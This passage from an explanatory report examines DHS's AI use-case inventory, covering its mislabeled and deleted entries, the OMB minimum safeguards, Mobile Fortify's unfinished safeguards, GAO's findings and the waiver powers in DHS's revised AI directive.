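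The wrong "pre-deployment" status also meant that DHS did not have to report on the tool's safeguards, even though the tool is high-impact and ICE uses it in immigration interviews. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that ICE had hidden the tool's use from the public, "intentionally or not". He also praised the corrected entry, which names the vendor and describes the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. ICE had disclosed the tool in January, but not that officers were already using it. There is no public evidence that ICE concealed this on purpose.

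This is probably the translation tool that DHS judged not to be rights-impacting in 2024. The component and purpose match, and ICE was still developing that tool when Just Security wrote about it in January 2025. But neither Just Security nor FedScoop gives an entry number, and ICE has had other translation projects. According to GovWin IQ, ICE's 2026 budget included $1.4 million in new funding to use AI in a mobile translation app, which may or may not be the listed tool. Comparing the ID numbers in DHS's 2024 and 2025 spreadsheets could settle the question.

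If the two entries describe the same tool, DHS reversed its decision on the label. It must have done so by January 2026, because FedScoop reported that the July revision raised only one use to high-impact, a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine. The reversal would support Just Security's objection to the original exemption.

Two other entries in the July revision have dates that may only appear to conflict with their status. The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water, was listed as a pilot in January, although it had been operational since September 2024. ICE's license plate tool moved back to the pilot stage in July, despite an operational date of September 2025. A pilot can involve real operations, so these dates may record when the trials began. This does not explain the translation tool's entry, because a tool in use cannot also be awaiting deployment.

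The Coast Guard has since retired its detection tool. ICE has retired Hurricane Score, first deployed in February 2019, and an AI résumé screener deployed only in January 2026. The screener had an entry because it started just in time for the January edition. A tool that starts in February and ends by autumn might never appear unless DHS adds it in a revision between yearly editions.

### What an outsider can detect

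Readers can spot few of these problems from a single edition. The January 2026 entry for the translation tool had no start date, so nothing in it contradicted the claim that ICE had not deployed the tool. Readers of the first inventory also had no way to know about the disagreement over Automated Scoring and Feedback.

Readers can compare editions to find changed labels, corrected dates and deleted entries, especially where ID numbers are available. For example, DHS deleted AskTSA without explanation. If it had stopped using the tool, it should first have marked the entry as retired. DHS may have had a good reason for the deletion, such as deciding that the tool did not belong on the list, but outsiders who compare the editions can at least ask why the entry was removed.

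Anyone looking for a tool that has never had an entry needs other sources, such as budgets, contracts and news reports. Journalists reported on the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, in use since May 2025, before FedScoop found it newly listed in January 2026. DHS also publishes privacy impact assessments for many systems that handle personal information, but Just Security notes that DHS does not systematically state in them whether a system uses AI, and has urged it to add that information.

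Even with those sources, outsiders cannot estimate how many uses are missing. The ID numbers do not run in sequence, so gaps between them do not show how many entries are hidden. M-24-10 directed agencies to publish aggregate information about uses they did not list individually, but Hysen said this was unnecessary at DHS because every use covered by the memo now had its own entry.

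## What the entries say about risks and safeguards

The inventory includes answers about safeguards only for the deployed uses that DHS labels, which make up at most a quarter of the department's active AI. Most of those answers state that a safeguard exists but give no results.

### The minimum practices

In M-24-10, OMB gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to put its minimum practices in place for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. M-25-21 set a new deadline of April 3, 2026 for a somewhat shorter list of practices that applies to high-impact AI.

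| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes, as part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Training for operators | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | Yes | Yes |
| Human review or appeal | Rights-impacting AI | Yes, when appropriate |
| Feedback from the public | Rights-impacting AI | Yes, where appropriate |
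| Checks for discrimination | Rights-impacting AI | No separate practice |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Rights-impacting AI | No |
| Option to opt out | Rights-impacting AI | Pilots only, when possible |
| Plain-language public documentation | Yes | No |

Under M-25-21, OMB still asks that the impact assessment describe any data about legally protected groups and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. But it no longer tells agencies to compare how well a tool works for different groups, so a review under the newer memo might not have prompted the bias test on Hurricane Score.

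Under both memos, an agency must stop using a tool that misses the deadline. Both also let the Chief AI Officer waive a practice for a particular tool if following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. M-25-21 requires the officer to recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and requires the agency to publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

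M-24-10 also allowed OMB to grant extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 has no extensions, but it exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. During a pilot, agencies should still follow the practices where feasible.

### What DHS disclosed in 2024

Two weeks after the first deadline, Hysen reported that 24 of the 29 deployed labeled uses complied. OMB had granted extensions for the other five, and he had issued no waivers. DHS itself assessed whether the 24 complied. Fourteen of them involved face recognition or face capture, and DHS had already approved those under a 2023 directive that requires testing to national and international standards and prohibits staff from taking enforcement action based on face recognition alone. It rechecked those approvals against M-24-10 and put the other ten uses through a department-wide review.

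Hysen named the five tools with extensions:

- CBP Translate, the app for informal conversations with travelers
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which CBP used to search social media and other public sources
- Passive Body Scanner, which looks for objects hidden on pedestrians at CBP facilities
- Video Analysis Tool, which picks out faces in video evidence for ICE's criminal investigators

DHS was already using the five tools on the public while it still needed basic information from the vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. Just Security criticized the inventory for not giving a reason for each extension or arguing for keeping the tools running. Hysen's post partly answers the first criticism by giving one explanation for all five extensions, but it doesn't argue for keeping the tools running.

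CBP's entries were the least informative. According to Just Security, CBP gave the same paragraph about risks for every labeled use without an extension, and those uses made up about a third of the department's deployed labeled uses. In it, CBP said that "risks have been identified and mitigated" and that the details might be sensitive for law enforcement.

One of the entries was for CBP One, a mobile app for people seeking asylum at the border, which the Trump administration shut down on January 20, 2025. Critics had complained that the app worked in only three languages, often glitched and failed to recognize migrants with darker skin. DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy impact assessment several months before the entry, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing information. CBP has a better case for secrecy about its Passenger Targeting and Vetting system,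 which picks out travelers for extra scrutiny, because smugglers could exploit its weaknesses. But the entry for that system had the same paragraph as the CBP One entry, so readers couldn't tell where CBP had something to protect.

Longer answers were not always more useful. USCIS listed several risks for ARGOS, a tool that helps analysts look for fraud among companies using E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that workers may legally hold a job. The risks included weaker performance on unfamiliar data and a failure to recognize sarcasm. USCIS said it had set up bias monitoring and other checks, but it did not say what kind of bias it was looking for or how much it would tolerate.

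New America found that 90% of the 2024 entries had no answers to three important questions about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups and appeals. The rules probably explain most of these missing answers, rather than noncompliance. M-24-10 required the practices only for labeled uses, and the 24 that DHS had deployed and declared compliant were about 12% of the 198 entries New America counted, so a response rate of 10% is close to what one would expect.

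More worryingly, New America found that only 19% of projects had complete or widely available internal documentation on how their models were trained and evaluated. Among projects that involved contractors, only 16% reported performance metrics, and DHS had built only 5% of its use cases entirely by itself. Retired and early-stage projects lower these percentages, but the extensions show that DHS also lacked vendor information for some tools in daily use. New America also found no use case that offered people a way to appeal, although M-24-10 called for one, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI.

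DHS went beyond OMB's requirements by publishing Hysen's post, which explained individual rulings, and by holding webinars for outside groups that week. In January 2026 Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that DHS should again publish such material alongside its new inventory. DHS does not seem to have done so.

### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. They use a phone to take images of a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, which submits them to government matching systems and returns possible matches with biographical details.

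ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, according to the third-party site's copy of the January 2026 entry, *Mobile Fortify*. The news site 404 Media first reported on it that June. DHS revised its inventory in July without adding the app. In November, EPIC (2025) and other groups objected in a letter that ICE was treating the app's results as definitive proof of immigration status, contrary to DHS's rule against relying on face recognition alone. They also said ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specific to the app.

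When DHS first listed the app in January 2026, ICE marked every safeguard as in progress, including pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the fail-safe and the appeal process. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

OMB's timetable may have allowed this. M-24-10 required testing and an impact assessment before anyone used a new rights-impacting tool, but M-25-21 replaced it about seven weeks before ICE launched the app. M-25-21 also calls for an assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies until April 2026 to document the practices. DHS seems to have treated that date as the deadline for all the practices themselves.

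In the mid-2026 revision, ICE's answer on monitoring became "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," as quoted in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE gave no monitoring results or performance rate, so the public cannot tell whether the monitoring has detected any harm.

ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, and the January entry referred readers to CBP's entry for details. The duty to test still applies, and in M-25-21 OMB tells agencies without access to a model to use other methods, such as querying it and observing the outputs. CBP could test on behalf of both components, since the duty falls on DHS as a whole. But a useful test would have to include photos that ICE officers take in the field, because a face matcher's accuracy depends heavily on image quality.

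### The mid-2026 revision

EconoTimes dates the revision June 12, while FedScoop reported in mid-July that DHS had posted it that week. DHS most likely completed the data on June 12 and took another month to publish it. The June 11 start date for a TSA tool is consistent with this. Either way, DHS published the information on safeguards more than two months after the April 3 deadline.

Anex-Ries asked what had happened in the meantime. DHS may have finished the safeguards on time and published them late, or it may have kept using tools when it should have stopped. The entry for Mobile Fortify has no field for the date ICE completed each safeguard, so the revision doesn't show which happened.

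| Use case | Change | DHS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact to exempted; safeguards deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (USCIS) | High-impact to exempted | Output is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine (TSA) | Raised to high-impact; safeguards added | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved back to pilot; safeguards deleted | None |
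| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment to deployed | None reported |
| AskTSA (TSA) | Deleted | None |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard), source code tool (CBP), Hurricane Score and résumé screener (ICE) | Retired | None reported |

The change to Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity is the hardest to defend. Bowman said CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of ..." OMB's rules allow the deletion because the tool is no longer labeled, but they also require agencies to publish their reasons for each exemption, and none is published for this tool.

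DHS justified exempting the Consular Consolidated Database by describing it as an advanced search function for applicants' data. USCIS officers use the database to screen visa applications, with face recognition to detect fraud. Critics of the principal-basis test will probably find DHS's reason unconvincing.

Bowman praised the upgrade of Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool, as a sign that reclassification can work. But he objected that TSA had marked an appeal process as not applicable, even though a mistake could stop someone from traveling or lead to their detention. OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate", which gives TSA some discretion, but TSA would still need a good reason to omit them for a tool with those consequences.

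ICE's license plate tool helps investigators spot vehicle movements and patterns. In January, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the tool was still undergoing an impact assessment and an independent evaluation, and had no fail-safe. ICE was supposed to finish that work by April, but no longer had to once it called the tool a pilot. The pilot label may be accurate, but DHS gave no justification that would let readers judge whether the tool met OMB's limits on a pilot's scale and duration.

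An agency that retires a tool also no longer has to complete its safeguards. Three of the four retired tools were high-impact. ICE's résumé screener, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants, had unfinished safeguards in January, so the deadline may be why ICE dropped it. The deadline is less likely to explain why ICE dropped Hurricane Score, which DHS had declared compliant in 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

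If DHS doesn't say why it stopped using a tool, outsiders can't tell whether the tool failed its tests or lost its funding. DHS has given such reasons before. In 2024, Hysen disclosed that budget constraints would end the use of Fivecast ONYX.

### Complete entries with little in them

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. Some had left out required items, such as a use case's stage of development. GAO recommended that DHS add the required information to its inventory. DHS responded in March 2024 by sending GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained.

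According to EconoTimes, a small news site, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. No other outlet seems to have reported this, and EconoTimes does not quote GAO's wording, so the scope of the finding is uncertain. The finding was probably a follow-up to the 2023 recommendation.

If the account is accurate, GAO reached this conclusion while every safeguard for Mobile Fortify was still unfinished. The two are consistent because "in-progress" is one of the form's standard answers, so DHS can fill in the field before the safeguard is finished.

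Most of the detail that outsiders want should be in the impact assessments. Under M-25-21, an assessment must cover a tool's expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs and its potential effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also include any comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the tool, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. But OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessments. In the inventory, DHS reports whether each assessment is finished and describes the tool's potential impacts.

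Other governments require more. Canada started a similar registry in 2025 and also has a directive requiring transparent risk scoring and impact assessment for automated systems used in administrative decisions, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). A 2016 French law gives people affected by automated administrative decisions the right to be notified and to appeal to a human reviewer.

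Publishing DHS's assessments in full could help people evade detection, and some assessments would contain vendors' trade secrets. DHS could remove the sensitive passages and still publish an error rate or the number of successful appeals.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (October 2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met "even the minimal transparency standards" set by the Trump administration. According to EconoTimes, they also argued that the inventory has too little detail for the public to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

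The complaint about detail is consistent with GAO's reported finding, since OMB asks for so little detail. The charge that DHS broke the standards is harder to reconcile with that finding, unless the breach involves something GAO did not check or DHS changed after February. CBP exempted Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity after February without explaining why, which supports the charge for at least that entry.

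### Waivers under the new DHS policy

DHS also has its own AI rules. In 2024 Hysen wrote that where they differed from OMB's, the department met the higher standard. A revised directive that took effect in September 2026 makes any extra protection easier to remove. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the directive allows the Chief AI Officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals.

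Bowman objected that waivers never expire and require neither independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices nor notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Levinson-Waldman told Wilkinson that any competent Chief AI Officer could explain away a conflict.

That condition should still protect the inventory. Congress requires DHS to keep one, and M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the directive does not allow the Chief AI Officer to drop entries or skip the minimum practices. If the officer waives one of those practices under M-25-21, DHS must still tell OMB and publish a summary.

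OMB has no comparable rule for waivers of DHS's own bans. In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify potential crime or fraud before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive, and that its AI use is subject to reporting requirements. But if the Chief AI Officer waived the surveillance ban for such a system, DHS could fill in every field OMB requires without mentioning the waiver.
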